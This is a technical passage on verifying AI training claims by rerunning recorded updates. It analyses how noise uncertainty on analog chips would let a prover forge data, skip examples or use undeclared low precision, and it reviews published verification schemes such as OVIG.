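More noise would make little difference if the verifier knew its exact level. If the error were 20% of the update instead of 10%, the smallest deviation the verifier could catch at these rates would rise from about 0.9% to about 1.9%. At 10% noise, a larger model with a billion independent errors would bring it below 0.2%.

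### When the noise level is uncertain

No verifier will know the noise level that precisely. Suppose it knows only that the error is 10% give or take a fifth, so that honest provers may have errors anywhere between 8% and 12%. To avoid rejecting an honest prover with a noisy chip, the verifier sets δ at 12%. (Strictly, it has to be slightly higher, since about half the honest updates from a chip with exactly 12% error would otherwise fail.)

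If the prover's actual error is ε, a deviation passes as long as its length is below

√(δ² − ε²)

This is √(144 − 100), or about 6.6% of the update, for a chip with 10% error, and √(144 − 64), or about 8.9%, for a chip with 8% error. A verifier who knew the noise level exactly would have caught a deviation of 1%.

In this example, uncertainty about the noise level makes deviations harder to detect than the noise itself does. Doubling a known noise level raised the smallest detectable deviation by about one percentage point, while a 20% uncertainty raised it by six to eight. A bigger model doesn't help. With a billion weights, the honest distance would vary even less, but the verifier still couldn't tell whether a distance of 11% came from a noisy chip or from a quiet chip with a deviation.

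If the verifier knows the noise level ε to within a fraction u in either direction and puts δ at the top of the range, the largest deviation that can pass on the quietest chip is

2ε√u

With ε at 10% and u at 20%, this gives the 8.9% above. The room for a deviation shrinks with the square root of the uncertainty, so cutting the uncertainty from 20% to 5% only halves that room, to about 4.5% of the update. Reducing the room to 1% requires an uncertainty of 0.25%.

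Under this formula, the room for deviation is proportional to the noise, so the problem is much less serious on GPUs. If honest reruns differ by 0.01% of the update, a 20% uncertainty in the noise level leaves room for a deviation of only 0.009%.

This limit is well known in radio engineering. To check whether a channel is idle, a receiver can compare the total energy on it with the energy expected from noise alone. The channel's noise corresponds to honest reproduction error, a weak transmission to the deviation, and the number of radio samples to the number of weights. If the noise power is known exactly, taking more samples lets the receiver detect ever weaker transmissions.

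*Eigenvalue based Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for Cognitive Radio* (2008) simulated the detection of a signal with one hundredth of the noise power. Increasing the number of samples from 40,000 to 180,000 improved detection when the noise power was known, but made almost no difference when it was uncertain. With uncertain noise power, the receiver also raised far more false alarms than the 10% allowed. In *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing*, Bollig, Disch and colleagues (2016) use the term SNR wall for the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) below which a detector can't work reliably, however many samples it has.

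For a verifier, the 20% is mostly a problem of variation between chips and over time, not of sampling. With a million independent errors, one pair of honest reruns can measure a chip's noise level to within about 0.07%, but that measurement describes only that chip on that day. The prover's chip may be noisier or quieter because of how it was made, its temperature, its age, or changes in the training itself. The verifier therefore needs measurements from many chips and many stages of training.

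One response is to set a separate threshold for each update from the spread of its reruns. Alimoğlu tested a similar rule, calculating a threshold for each answer. With five reruns, these thresholds caught 19 of 29 fabrications, compared with 9 for the best constant threshold, and neither method rejected any honest answers. With three reruns, the separate thresholds rejected 3 of 15 honest answers. The numbers are small, and Alimoğlu did not put the rule into use. For training, the approach also assumes that the verifier's chip is about as noisy as the prover's.

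A dishonest prover can break that assumption, because the verifier can't be sure which machine produced the record. Suppose the expected 10% consists of two equal and independent errors, one from the prover's chip and one from the verifier's, each about 7.1% of the update. If the prover actually used an exact digital machine, only the verifier's error remains. The prover can then add a deviation of about 7.1% to the record, which will still lie 10% from the rerun, as an honest record would. Knowing the declared chip's exact noise level would not help, because the million-weight calculation applies only if the verifier knows the noise in the record itself.

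### When errors move together

The example assumed that the errors in a million weights are independent, but on analog hardware many of them will have shared causes. A change in a laser's brightness affects every number the light carries, and a fault in one wire affects every sum the wire collects.

Correlated errors make the total length of the error less predictable. Suppose the error is the sum of m fixed patterns across the weights, each with an independent random strength and all equally large on average. The length then typically varies by a fraction 1/√(2m), so the verifier has to use m in the calculation instead of the number of weights. The table repeats the calculation for 10% noise, with the same error rates and an exactly known noise level.

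| Independent patterns | Typical variation in the error's length | Smallest deviation caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.07% | about 0.9% of the update |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | about 3% |
| 100 | 7% | about 10% |

With 100 patterns, an honest distance could easily be anywhere between 8.6% and 11.4%. A 3% deviation shifts the typical distance from 10% to 10.44%, which is too small a change to detect within that range.

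Systematic error on real chips could have few independent patterns. The photonic core that Ren and colleagues built has 256 weight cells, which they reused for larger matrices. If a network with a million weights ran entirely on such a core, and each cell had one fixed error, the systematic error would have at most 256 independent patterns, and its length would vary by 4.4% or more from chip to chip. If systematic error made up the whole 10%, a 4.4% variation would be about 0.44 percentage points, the same as the shift from a 3% deviation. This variation would not show up in repeated reruns on one chip.

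A single strong pattern can cause a similar problem even when most of the error is independent. Suppose the independent part is 9.5% of the update, and one shared pattern, such as a change in overall brightness, typically adds 3%. The distance is still usually about 10%, but it reaches about 11.2% when the shared pattern is twice its typical strength. The verifier can't tell from the distance alone whether the extra error came from the laser or the prover, but it might be able to tell from the error's direction if it has measured the pattern beforehand.

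A verifier might try to work without knowing the noise level by checking the errors for structure instead of size. Some radio receivers do this by comparing the strongest and weakest combinations of their samples, using the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the samples' correlation matrix. Independent noise alone gives a ratio close to 1 whatever its power, and a transmission raises the ratio because it makes the samples correlated.

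Bollig and colleagues showed that this method has a wall too, because noise can also be correlated. If the strongest correlation between two noise samples is ρ, then even with unlimited data and no transmission, the ratio is at least

(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

A correlation of 0.1 gives a ratio of 1.22 on an empty channel. If the strength of the noise correlation is unknown, the receiver can't distinguish a weak transmission from correlated noise, however long it measures.

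A verifier of analog training would face the same difficulty if it looked for patterns in the differences between the training record and the rerun. It would have to know which patterns chips produce in honest training, how strong those patterns are, and how much they vary between chips.

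## Whether fabricated updates would pass a wider threshold

On an analog chip whose error is 10%, known only to within a fifth of its value, a deviation of 6% to 9% of the update could pass. If a dishonest prover makes up an update without any training, it will usually fall far outside that tolerance, provided the verifier sets the threshold relative to the update's length. A real update recorded with the wrong training data is harder to catch, because it can be close to the result of the verifier's rerun.

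### Updates with no training behind them

Researchers have shown that records fabricated with little computation and no real training can pass a fixed threshold. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists designing training proofs that resist such records as an unsolved problem.

Fang and colleagues, who suggested scaling the threshold with the length of the update, gave this rule:

δ = α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

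Here g is the recorded update, g′ is the verifier's rerun, the double bars mean length, and α is a number the verifier chooses. The tolerance is very small when the update is very short.

The rule also limits the angle between the recorded update and the rerun. Fang and colleagues prove that for any angle, some α keeps the two updates within it. Directions within a given angle of g form a cone, and a small enough ball around the tip of g fits inside it. If g is twice as long, the ball can be twice as wide, so the threshold can grow in proportion to the length of g.

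With α = 1, the largest angle between g and g′ at which a record can pass is 60 degrees. If g and g′ start from the same point, they form two sides of a triangle, and the distance between record and rerun is the third. The record passes only if this third side is no longer than either of the others. The angle opposite it is then at most 60 degrees, because the three angles add up to 180. In general, the largest angle is 2 arcsin(α/2), which is 29 degrees for α = 0.5 and about 6 degrees for α = 0.1.

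If the rule used ‖g‖ alone instead of the shorter of the two lengths, the limit at α = 1 would be 90 degrees, and a prover could widen its own tolerance by recording a longer update.

In a model with a million weights, two unrelated directions are almost exactly perpendicular, typically to within a tenth of a degree. The distance between two perpendicular updates is always greater than the length of either. A verifier using α = 1 would therefore reject an update in an unrelated direction, whatever its length.

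Fang and colleagues tested the rule with α = 1, and every spoof known at the time failed. To check whether the rule would also reject honest runs with very short updates, they trained a model honestly with a learning rate a hundred times smaller, and it passed in all five runs. They don't claim the rule is optimal, and they leave open whether a prover could get around an optimal one.

Setting α = 1 is still very loose. If honest error is 10% of the update, the verifier would accept a deviation almost as long as the update. To catch smaller deviations, the verifier has to lower α to just above the largest relative error found in calibration.

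### When honest noise is longer than the update

On a GPU, honest error is normally a tiny share of the update, but the rule fails when the error outgrows the update. Suppose the verifier reruns the training on an exact digital machine, so that all the error comes from the prover's chip. At α = 1, an honest record then passes only if the error is shorter than the exact update. The limit is the same if the verifier's chip is equally noisy. Two independent errors make the distance between the two updates 1.4 times as long, but at the limit the noise also makes each update 1.4 times as long.

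Analog chips should stay well inside this limit early in training, since rough estimates put their error at 1.4% to 20% for a batch of 200 examples. If the chip's absolute error stays the same while the updates shrink, an error that starts at 20% reaches the limit when the updates are a fifth of their original length, and one that starts at 1.4% reaches it when they are about a seventieth.

When updates shrink because the learning rate is lower, the relative error from the gradient hardly changes, which probably explains why the honest run with the tiny learning rate passed. But an in-memory chip also makes errors when it writes and reads weights, and the size of these errors doesn't depend on the learning rate. If they came to 5% of the update, a learning rate a hundred times smaller would raise them to 500%, and an honest prover would fail.

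Raising α does little to help. At α = 1.41, an update of the same length as the rerun's is allowed to point up to 90 degrees away from it, so about half of all unrelated updates of that length would pass.

Fang and colleagues argue that honest noise should disturb the direction of an update less than its other properties, because training succeeds in spite of the noise, and an update in the opposite direction would raise the loss. On analog hardware, this argument applies to long stretches of training but not to every step. Suppose each step has a random error three times as long as the exact update. A single recorded step would then point about 72 degrees away from the exact update. Over 100 steps in a steady direction, the update grows a hundredfold and the error only tenfold, so the total is about 17 degrees off. Such a chip could train a good model even though nearly all its single-step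 records failed at α = 1.

The direction of a very noisy record still provides some evidence. If the error were ten times as long as the update, an honest record would be about 84 degrees from an exact rerun, while an unrelated record would be almost exactly 90 degrees from it. With a million independent errors, the verifier could easily tell these apart, although the distance rule would reject both. The angle would show only that the record had some connection to the declared training, not that the prover had carried out all of it.

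### Recomputing longer intervals

A verifier can also reduce the relative error by recomputing more steps at a time. If the steps point in a steady direction, the update grows in proportion to the number of steps k, while random error grows as √k, so the relative error falls as 1/√k. Noise from reading the weights shrinks even faster relative to the update, because it enters only when the prover saves a checkpoint.

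Lengthening the interval k helps only when the error is random and the updates are steady. Systematic error grows in proportion to k, so its share of a steady update stays the same. If the steps point in unrelated directions, the update grows only as √k, as random error does, and a longer interval gains nothing. Real training lies between steady updates and unrelated steps. Late in training the steps often move around a low point of the loss, so longer intervals probably help least when the updates are smallest.

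Longer intervals also give each error more later steps to affect. Whether it then shrinks or grows depends on the shape of the loss. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, study what happens when someone replaces a data point early in training. They prove that if the loss is shaped like a single smooth bowl and the learning rate is small enough, the two final models differ by less than the original difference between the gradients. (The proof also limits how much later uses of the replaced point can differ.)

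The losses of deep networks have many valleys, and a small difference can send training into another one. Dixit and colleagues illustrate this with a one-weight model whose loss has two valleys. Replacing one data point in the first of 20 updates moved the final weight from about −2 to about 2. In larger experiments, *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues, 2023) found that small errors grew during training into clearly different final models.

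The table shows how the two effects combine in a hypothetical case. Each step has a random error twice as long as its update, the updates point in a steady direction, and the verifier reruns the steps on an exact machine. The last column also assumes that existing errors grow by 1% at every step.

| Steps in the interval | Honest error as a share of the update, errors don't spread | Honest error as a share of the update, errors grow 1% per step |
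|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200% | 200% |
| 12 | 58% | 61% |
| 80 | 22% | 35% |
| 300 | 12% | 93% |
| 500 | 9% | 408% |

If errors grow by 1% per step, the best interval is about 80 steps. Beyond that the relative error rises again, and by 500 steps an honest prover would fail at α = 1. For other small growth rates, the best interval is roughly 0.8 divided by the growth rate, or about 8 steps for 10% growth. A verifier would have to measure the growth rate on honest runs, and that rate may change during training.

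Long intervals help against records that are false throughout, but they make a few false steps harder to detect because the verifier compares only the endpoints. If a prover fabricated one step out of 80, the interval's total update would change by a few percent at most, far less than the 35% honest error in the table.

On GPUs, the trade-off favours short intervals. Fang and colleagues found that an earlier spoof, which had passed with an interval of 100 steps and a generous threshold, failed on the same image data when they cut both by a factor of ten. They conclude that the verifier, not the prover, should choose the interval.

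### Real updates recorded with the wrong data

A prover may train a model in full on data it wants to conceal, then submit the true checkpoints with a record that names different data. Researchers call this data forging. For example, a developer who must delete someone's personal data from a model may falsely claim to have retrained without it. Dixit and colleagues point out that real retraining is expensive and may produce a noticeably different model, so the developer has a motive to cheat.

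A threshold with α = 1 offers little protection here, because the recorded updates come from real training. The verifier needs to know how close a rerun on the false data can come to the recorded weights. Suliman and colleagues measured this for published forging methods on the same four small networks and GPUs they used to measure honest error. In their test, the forger must replace the data for a randomly chosen step with valid data that differs in at least one example. Images, for instance, must have pixel values in the normal range. The verifier then reruns the step on its own hardware.

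| What the forger replaced | Number format | Distance, compared with the largest honest error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | 32-bit or float16 | at least 10,000 times |
| Whole batch | bfloat16 | about 100 times |
| One example | 32-bit or float16 | about 10 to nearly 100,000 times |
| One example in a batch of 100 | bfloat16 | about the same to 10 times |

Replacing a single example is easier because the other examples still contribute the same gradients. It is easier still when the model's loss on that example is already low, because the example's gradient is then small and swapping in another easy example barely changes the update. Early in training, most losses are high, and the forged updates were farther from the real ones.

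This unevenness makes forgery harder, because an example normally appears in every epoch and the forger has to replace it each time. In the 78,000-step run described earlier, which has 200 epochs, a verifier that rechecks a random 3% of the steps would rerun about six of the 200 steps that contain a given example.

Suliman and colleagues conclude that the existing methods can't fool a verifier who has measured honest error carefully, but they warn that widening the threshold to avoid rejecting honest provers makes forgery easier. Honest error was much larger with bfloat16, and the margin for whole batches fell from at least 10,000 to about 100. The distance caused by false data probably changed little between number formats, because it depends mainly on the data and the weights.

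### What the GPU margins imply for analog chips

A search of one preprint archive found no similar tests on analog or photonic hardware, either for substituted data or for updates made without any training. That is unsurprising, since training on such chips is still small in scale. *Photonic-Electronic Integrated Circuits for High-Performance Computing and AI Accelerators* (2024) notes that errors from noise usually increase with the number of noise sources on the chip, so circuits large enough for serious training may be noisier than today's small ones.

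The GPU results give only a rough idea of what would happen on analog hardware, because they are multiples of a GPU error that Suliman and colleagues don't report as a share of the update. If that error was 0.01% of the update, replacing a whole batch in 32-bit training produced a distance of at least 100% of the update, which would stand out against 10% analog noise. If it was 0.001%, the distance could have been as little as 10%, the same size as the noise. For bfloat16, the GPU error would have to be at least 0.1% of the update for the forged update's distance to reach 10%.

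Counting examples avoids this uncertainty. If each example's gradient in a batch of 200 is ten times as long as the batch average, each example's contribution is 10/200, or 5%, as long as the update. Replacing one example with an unrelated one removes one contribution and adds another in a different direction, which changes the update by about 7%. The changes from several replacements add up like random errors, growing with the square root of their number.

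| Examples replaced out of 200 | Change in the update |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 8 | 20% |
| 200 | 100% |

These figures assume the prover picks replacements blindly. A prover who chose them carefully could replace more examples for the same change, but the published GPU results don't show how many more at analog tolerances.

If the hardware has 10% noise and the verifier knows that level only to within a fifth of its value, a prover could blindly replace roughly one example in a batch of 200, perhaps one person's data, without being caught. In the million-weight case, a verifier who knew the noise level exactly would easily catch the replacement. To hide a large forbidden dataset, a prover would have to replace many examples in many batches, and blind replacement on that scale would still stand out.

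Dixit and colleagues ask what share of all possible data points would give nearly the same gradient as the original. In linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, a data point's gradient lies along the same line as the point itself, so a substitute must lie along nearly the same line as the original. The two lines can differ by at most 0.006 degrees if the tolerance is 0.01% of the gradient's length, and by up to 5.7 degrees if it is 10%. When the tolerance equals the gradient's length, there is no limit on direction.

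The more inputs each data point has, the fewer points meet this condition. For d inputs, Dixit and colleagues prove an upper bound that grows as the d-th power of the tolerance, as long as the tolerance is below about half the gradient's length. With ten inputs, raising the tolerance from 0.01% to 10% raises the bound by a factor of 10³⁰. Even so, if the gradient has length 1 and the data lie within distance 1 of the origin, the bound at a 10% tolerance is about one in a billion.

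An honest prover would therefore almost never use a matching point by accident. The rarity of these points is less of an obstacle to a dishonest prover, who can search for one. Dixit and colleagues accept that forgers can construct such points, but argue that the points would look unusual beside ordinary data. Their exact figures are for single data points in very simple models. For smooth losses in general, they prove a weaker bound, under which the share of matching points still shrinks with the tolerance, but more slowly.

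### Whether to accept any error at all

Researchers disagree about whether a verifier checking for substituted data should accept any difference between the recorded and recomputed weights. Baluta and colleagues would accept none. In their view, training on a computer is a fixed sequence of operations, so a rerun with the original random seeds, software and hardware should match exactly, and any error indicates foul play. They give conditions that a verifier can test on a checkpoint. If the conditions are met, no other set of samples could have produced exactly those weights. Every checkpoint they sampled met the conditions, including some that earlier researchers had considered forgeable because they counted a close match as a successful forgery.

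Suliman and colleagues agree that exact matching is possible when the verifier has the original hardware and software, and say it may be necessary for high-stakes uses such as medical models. But they call it unrealistic as a general rule, because the verifier often doesn't have the original machine, and an honest prover who trained on a different type of GPU would fail.

Suliman and colleagues also point out that the proof by Baluta and colleagues covers only existing forging methods. For fully connected networks, Suliman's group proves that two different single examples with ordinary labels can't give the same gradient. But if the batch is large enough relative to the network's first layer, infinitely many different batches give exactly the same gradient. Nobody knows an efficient way to find one that contains only valid data, and the group conjectures that the search may be computationally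 infeasible. Exact matching therefore rules out today's forgeries, but not every possible forgery.

Later work has weakened the case for error tolerance on GPUs. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* examines whether the prover can give the verifier extra information that removes the effect of hardware differences. If this approach or the chip simulators of Badash and colleagues prove practical for large training runs, a verifier could demand an exact match without owning the same type of GPU as the prover.

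Neither side's position carries over easily to analog chips. Baluta and colleagues rely on the computation being repeatable, but an analog chip doesn't repeat its own results. Suliman and colleagues rely on false data causing much larger distances than honest error does, but that margin could disappear for small substitutions. Extra information from the prover wouldn't solve the problem, because the prover would have to report the noise that occurred during training. The chip doesn't measure that noise separately, and a dishonest prover could report whatever noise made its record match.

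## Whether cheaper training would pass as the declared run

A prover can also cheat by using the declared data but doing less computation. It might leave some examples out of each batch, reuse an old gradient, or calculate at lower precision than it declared. The recorded update then approximates the correct one, so it can be closer to an honest rerun than an update made from unrelated data would be. *OVIG*, which presents a way to check outsourced training, tests whether a verifier can catch these shortcuts on GPUs.

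### How OVIG checks a run

Before training starts, the model's owner publishes the starting weights, the dataset, the optimizer settings, the random seeds and the order of the batches. These fix every step, so the owner can't later claim that a difference was a choice it was free to make. The owner also publishes the limits from the calibration. The developers calibrated on ten kinds of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, because the owner and the verifier will often have different chips.

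The prover trains the model and, at the end of each interval, saves the weights and any running averages the optimizer needs. It then publishes a commitment to the sequence of saved states, a short code that would no longer match if the prover changed any of them. The first state must match the published starting model, and the last must match the delivered model. Each state in between is both the end of one interval and the start of the next, so the prover can't invent a convenient starting point for every interval.

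A public source of randomness selects the intervals to rerun only after the prover commits, so the prover can't limit its cheating to intervals that won't be rerun. A committee of verifiers reruns each chosen interval and votes. If any interval fails, the prover loses its fee and a deposit.

Jia and colleagues compared recorded weights with rerun weights. In *OVIG*, the verifier also computes the gradient at each set of weights on the same batch of data and compares the two gradients. *OVIG* argues that operations such as clipping, which caps the length of a gradient before the program applies it, can shrink the trace that a cheat leaves in the weights. This is a weaker reason for comparing gradients than it seems, because the verifier computes both gradients from saved weights, so a cheat that barely changes the weights will usually barely change the gradients.

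Their other reason is that gradients reflect the shape of the loss. For small differences,

gradient difference ≈ H × (weight difference)

where H, the Hessian, is a table of how fast the slopes of the loss change in each direction. A deviation in a direction with curvature 100 changes the gradient a hundred times as much as an equally long deviation in a direction with curvature 1. The check is therefore strict about deviations that matter to the loss and lenient about the others. A cheat whose trace lies mostly in flat directions could pass a gradient check and still fail a comparison of weights.

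The verifier sorts the entries of the gradient difference by size and checks 23 points along the sorted list, from the 1st percentile to the maximum, each against its own limit. It does this once for absolute differences and once for differences relative to the size of the entries. A single distance wouldn't show how the differences are spread. A million entries that are each off by 1 give a distance of 1,000, and so do 100 entries that are each off by 100 while all the others match.

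The verifier can save time by checking a random sample of the entries. Sampling 200,000 out of about 24.9 million cut the time per check from 7.3 seconds to 0.04 seconds and hardly changed the percentiles. But apart from the maximum, the highest percentile with a limit is the 98th, so a deviation in very few entries shows up only in the maximum, and a sample can miss it. If a cheat altered 100 entries, a sample of 200,000 would have about a 55% chance of including any of them.

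### What it caught on GPUs

The developers tested a language model (Qwen3-4B), a text classifier (BERT-large), an image classifier (ResNet-152) and an image generator (Stable Diffusion 1.5). For each model, they recorded 1,000 intervals and tampered with 200 chosen at random. In the dropped-microbatch test, the prover split each batch into ten parts, called microbatches, and used only nine. Even with its limits tripled as a safety margin, the verifier caught every tampered interval. The table shows how far the deviations exceeded the limits on average for one-step intervals.

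| What the prover did | Size of the deviation, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|
| Dropped one microbatch in ten | 1,300 to 180,000 |
| Reused a gradient from an earlier step | 8,300 to 2.4 million |
| Computed in 16 bits and declared 32 | 2,200 to 22,000 |
| Altered the input data | 720 to 12,000 |

The smallest multiple came from changing a single token (a word or part of a word) in the language model's input. The developers also tested a prover who knew the limits and tried to change particular outputs while staying within them, but every attempt failed.

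The developers set the limits from the first 100 steps of a run, without the safety margin, and then checked the next 3,000 steps. The highest rate of false rejections for honest updates was 0.433%. Honest differences were largest early in training, so limits from the early steps were still wide enough later. That may not hold for relative limits on an analog chip, whose relative error can grow as the gradients shrink.

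Reusing the limits elsewhere worked less well, even with the safety margin. Limits from a set of mathematics problems rejected 11 of 1,000 honest intervals (1.1%) when the developers applied them to a set of general instructions. Limits from the general instructions caused no false rejections on the mathematics problems. Changing the verifier's GPU, the length of the inputs or the range of layers under training caused false rejections in at most 0.1% of intervals. In Nguyen and colleagues' framework, each verifier instead measures honest error on its own run and sets the tolerance a margin above the largest error it finds.

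Even on GPUs, the honest error can shift by about as much as the 20% uncertainty in the earlier analog examples. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* compared honest runs under a new version of the GPU software with its calibration runs. The average discrepancy was between 0.81 and 1.23 times the calibrated value for six of eight tasks, and lower for the other two.

For a run of a million steps, divided into intervals of 2,000 steps, *OVIG* added 14.3% to the computation when a five-member committee audited 5% of the intervals, and 3.1% when it audited 1%. Neither figure includes the calibration. The long intervals also cut the prover's storage to 46.5 gibibytes, from the 90.6 tebibytes needed to save every step. The run trained only 24.9 million of the model's roughly 4 billion weights, and full checkpoints would take about 160 times as much space.

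Auditing 5% of the intervals in such a run means rerunning 25 out of 500. If a prover cheated in 50 of the 500 and every cheated interval would fail, the audit would catch it about 93% of the time, and the prover would have saved at most a tenth of the work. A prover with something to hide in a single interval would escape detection 95% of the time. The developers rely on the deposit to deter cheating and assume that provers weigh gains against losses. They estimate that a deposit of about $490 is enough when the committee audits 5% of the intervals, and about $2,440 when it audits 1%. A deposit of that size would not deter a prover who values concealment far more than the contract.

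The developers limit their claim to deviations that show up in the gradients of the weights under training. They exclude attacks on the optimizer's running averages and assume that most of the committee is honest. They ran all their tests on digital chips. It is unknown how far analog noise would force the verifier to widen the limits. If the factor were a thousand, roughly the increase from an honest error of 0.01% of the update to one of 10%, the altered token would fall within the limits. The dropped microbatch in the image classifier would exceed them by a factor of only 1.3, while most of the reused gradients would still stand out.

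### Missing examples on noisy hardware

For reduced batches, a verifier can calculate the detection limit directly. Suppose the declared batch has B examples and the prover uses a random fraction f of them. The honest gradient is an average over all B examples, and the prover's gradient is an average over fB of them. If a single example's gradient typically lies a distance σ from the average over all the data, the full batch's gradient has a sampling noise of σ/√B. The gap between the two averages is typically

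σ √(1/(fB) − 1/B) = (σ/√B) × √((1 − f)/f)

Dividing by the length of the full batch's gradient gives the relative deviation

ρ √((1 − f)/f)

where ρ is the full batch's sampling noise relative to its gradient. Leaving out a tenth of the batch, as in the microbatch test, changes the update by ρ/3.

The cheat passes if this deviation fits into the room that the threshold leaves, which is 6.6% of the update when the verifier accepts 12% and the prover's chip has an error of 10%. Writing s for that room, the largest shortfall that the verifier can't see is

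1 − f = s² / (s² + ρ²)

This is about 2% of the batch at ρ = 0.5 and about 31% at ρ = 0.1. Large batches have a small ρ because leaving out some examples hardly changes an average over very many.

A verifier can find ρ for real training from the gradient noise scale, which *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) introduced to help developers choose batch sizes. Roughly, it is the batch size at which the sampling noise is as large as the true gradient, meaning the gradient averaged over all the data. If N is the noise scale, then ρ = √(N/(N + B)).

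| Batch size, as a multiple of the noise scale | ρ | Effect of leaving out a tenth of the batch | Largest unseen shortfall with 6.6% of room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 24% of the update | 0.9% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 17% | 1.7% |
| 24 | 0.20 | 6.7% | 10% |
| 99 | 0.10 | 3.3% | 31% |
| 999 | 0.03 | 1.1% | 81% |

Nearly all of the problem comes from not knowing the chip's noise level. In the earlier million-weight example, a verifier who knew the noise exactly could detect a deviation as small as about 0.9%. At that tolerance, the undetected shortfall at ρ = 0.1 falls from 31% to under 1%. On a GPU with a tolerance of 0.009%, the shortfall is less than a millionth of the batch.

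Measured noise scales differ widely between kinds of training. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports noise scales from more than 400 runs, reaching about a million tokens for language models, tens of thousands of images for image classifiers, and hundreds of images for diffusion models, which generate images. The batches in those runs were at most a few times the largest noise scales, so the unnoticed shortfall would be a few percent or less late in training. But the noise scale rises as the loss falls, so early in a run the same batch can be many times the noise scale, and more of it can be left out unnoticed.

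Large language-model runs may be much more exposed. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) studied the critical batch size, above which a model learns less from the same amount of text. For models of 1 billion and 7 billion weights, it levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, several orders of magnitude above the noise scale. A batch of the critical size would then be perhaps a thousand times the noise scale, and a prover with 6.6% of room could leave out four-fifths of the batch.

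Aach and colleagues also found noise scales below the critical batch size in language models, but by a much smaller factor, and they note that the two studies define the critical size differently. Merrill and colleagues call the noise scale an unreliable guide to the critical batch size, partly because using it that way assumes plain gradient descent and a loss that curves equally in every direction. Most of this criticism doesn't apply to a verifier, who only needs the noise scale as a measure of noise. The optimizer still matters, because Adam, which most developers of language models use, rescales the change to each weight separately. The formula therefore describes the gradient exactly but the update only roughly.

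A verifier can measure ρ instead of borrowing it. Large training runs split each batch across several devices, and Aach and colleagues estimate the noise by comparing the gradient from one device with the combined gradient. Their equations imply that

ρ² = (R − 1) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of devices and R is the average squared length of one device's gradient divided by that of the combined gradient. With eight devices and R = 2.75, ρ is 0.5. The verifier can do this on exact digital machines while rerunning recorded steps, and can also rerun some steps with 90% or 70% of the batch to see how far the update really moves.

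Reusing the previous step's gradient saves a whole step, and a verifier can estimate the deviation this causes in the same way. If the true gradient barely changes from one step to the next, the two batches differ only in their sampling noise, and the relative deviation is about 1.4ρ. This is 71% at ρ = 0.5 and 14% at ρ = 0.1, both well above the 6.6% of room available. The deviation drops below 6.6% only when the batch is more than about 450 times the noise scale.

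Longer intervals can make missing examples harder to detect. When the updates point in a steady direction, k steps act like one step with a batch k times as large. With a batch three times the noise scale, an interval of 12 steps lowers ρ from 0.5 to about 0.16. If the chip's error is random, the error and the verifier's tolerance both shrink by a similar factor over the interval, so the detection limit barely changes. If the error is systematic, the room for undetected deviation stays at 6.6%, and the share of examples that could be skipped without detection rises from 2% to 14%.

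These figures assume the missing examples are a random part of the batch. If the prover left out examples that contribute little to the gradient, the shortfall could be larger.

How much this matters depends on why the verifier is checking. At ρ = 0.1, a batch missing 31% of its examples gives almost the same update as the full batch, so a customer would probably receive an equally good model and pay for computing that never happened. An inspector monitoring an agreement on AI development has more reason to worry, because nearly a third of the chips' time, recorded as declared training, would be free for undeclared training.

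### Undeclared low precision

Lower precision can save more than smaller batches do. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, trained 8-billion-weight language models on GPUs that support 4-bit arithmetic. Each GPU processed 18,800 tokens per second in bfloat16 and 37,200 with a 4-bit method, and the final training loss was only 2.11% higher with the 4-bit method. The savings are smaller with 8-bit formats. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) describes training up to 22% faster than in bfloat16, with nearly identical loss curves. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Quantization Training with Stochastic Rounding via Structured Subspace Randomness*, used 8-bit integers on Google's AI chips to make training steps 1.24 to 1.32 times as fast as in bfloat16.

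The customer would have trouble detecting the cheating from the finished model, because a loss 2% too high is hard to notice without an honest run for comparison. The verifier therefore has to look for it in the updates, and detection depends on how much the updates change at lower precision.

Papers often report error as a cosine similarity, which is 1 for two results that point in the same direction and 0 for two that are perpendicular. For two results of equal length with cosine similarity c, the relative distance between them is √(2(1 − c)). *Attn-QAT* (2026) compared low-precision versions of attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different words, with a bfloat16 version. The cosine similarity was about 0.9985 for 8-bit attention and 0.99 for 4-bit, which correspond to relative errors of about 5% and 14%.

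If a whole update had the same error as one attention operation, 8-bit training would fit within the 6.6% margin and 4-bit training would not. *Chronicals* (2026), a paper on a fine-tuning framework, gives an even lower error for 8-bit training, roughly 3%, but this figure is estimated rather than measured. The comparison with a single operation is also crude, because errors pass from layer to layer.

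Rounding errors can partly cancel, too. Wang and colleagues use stochastic rounding, in which the chip rounds each number up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. A gradient entry of 0.3 rounding steps becomes one full step with probability 0.3 and zero otherwise, so the typical error is about one and a half times the entry. These errors are independent and average out over many tokens, so a large batch hides rounding error just as it hides missing examples. Errors from rounding the weights don't average out across the batch, because every example passes through the same rounded weights.

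Some direct measurements of gradients show far larger errors. Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, fine-tuned Google's open model Gemma-4 on long prompts and compared bfloat16 gradients with 32-bit ones. In the upper third of the network, their cosine similarity was 0.96 or higher, which corresponds to a relative error of up to 28%. In the lower third, the two gradients were almost perpendicular. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) reports the same pattern in its worst cases. The error of the bfloat16 gradient was 2% to 13% of the gradient's length at the last layer and 14 to 117 times its length near the input.

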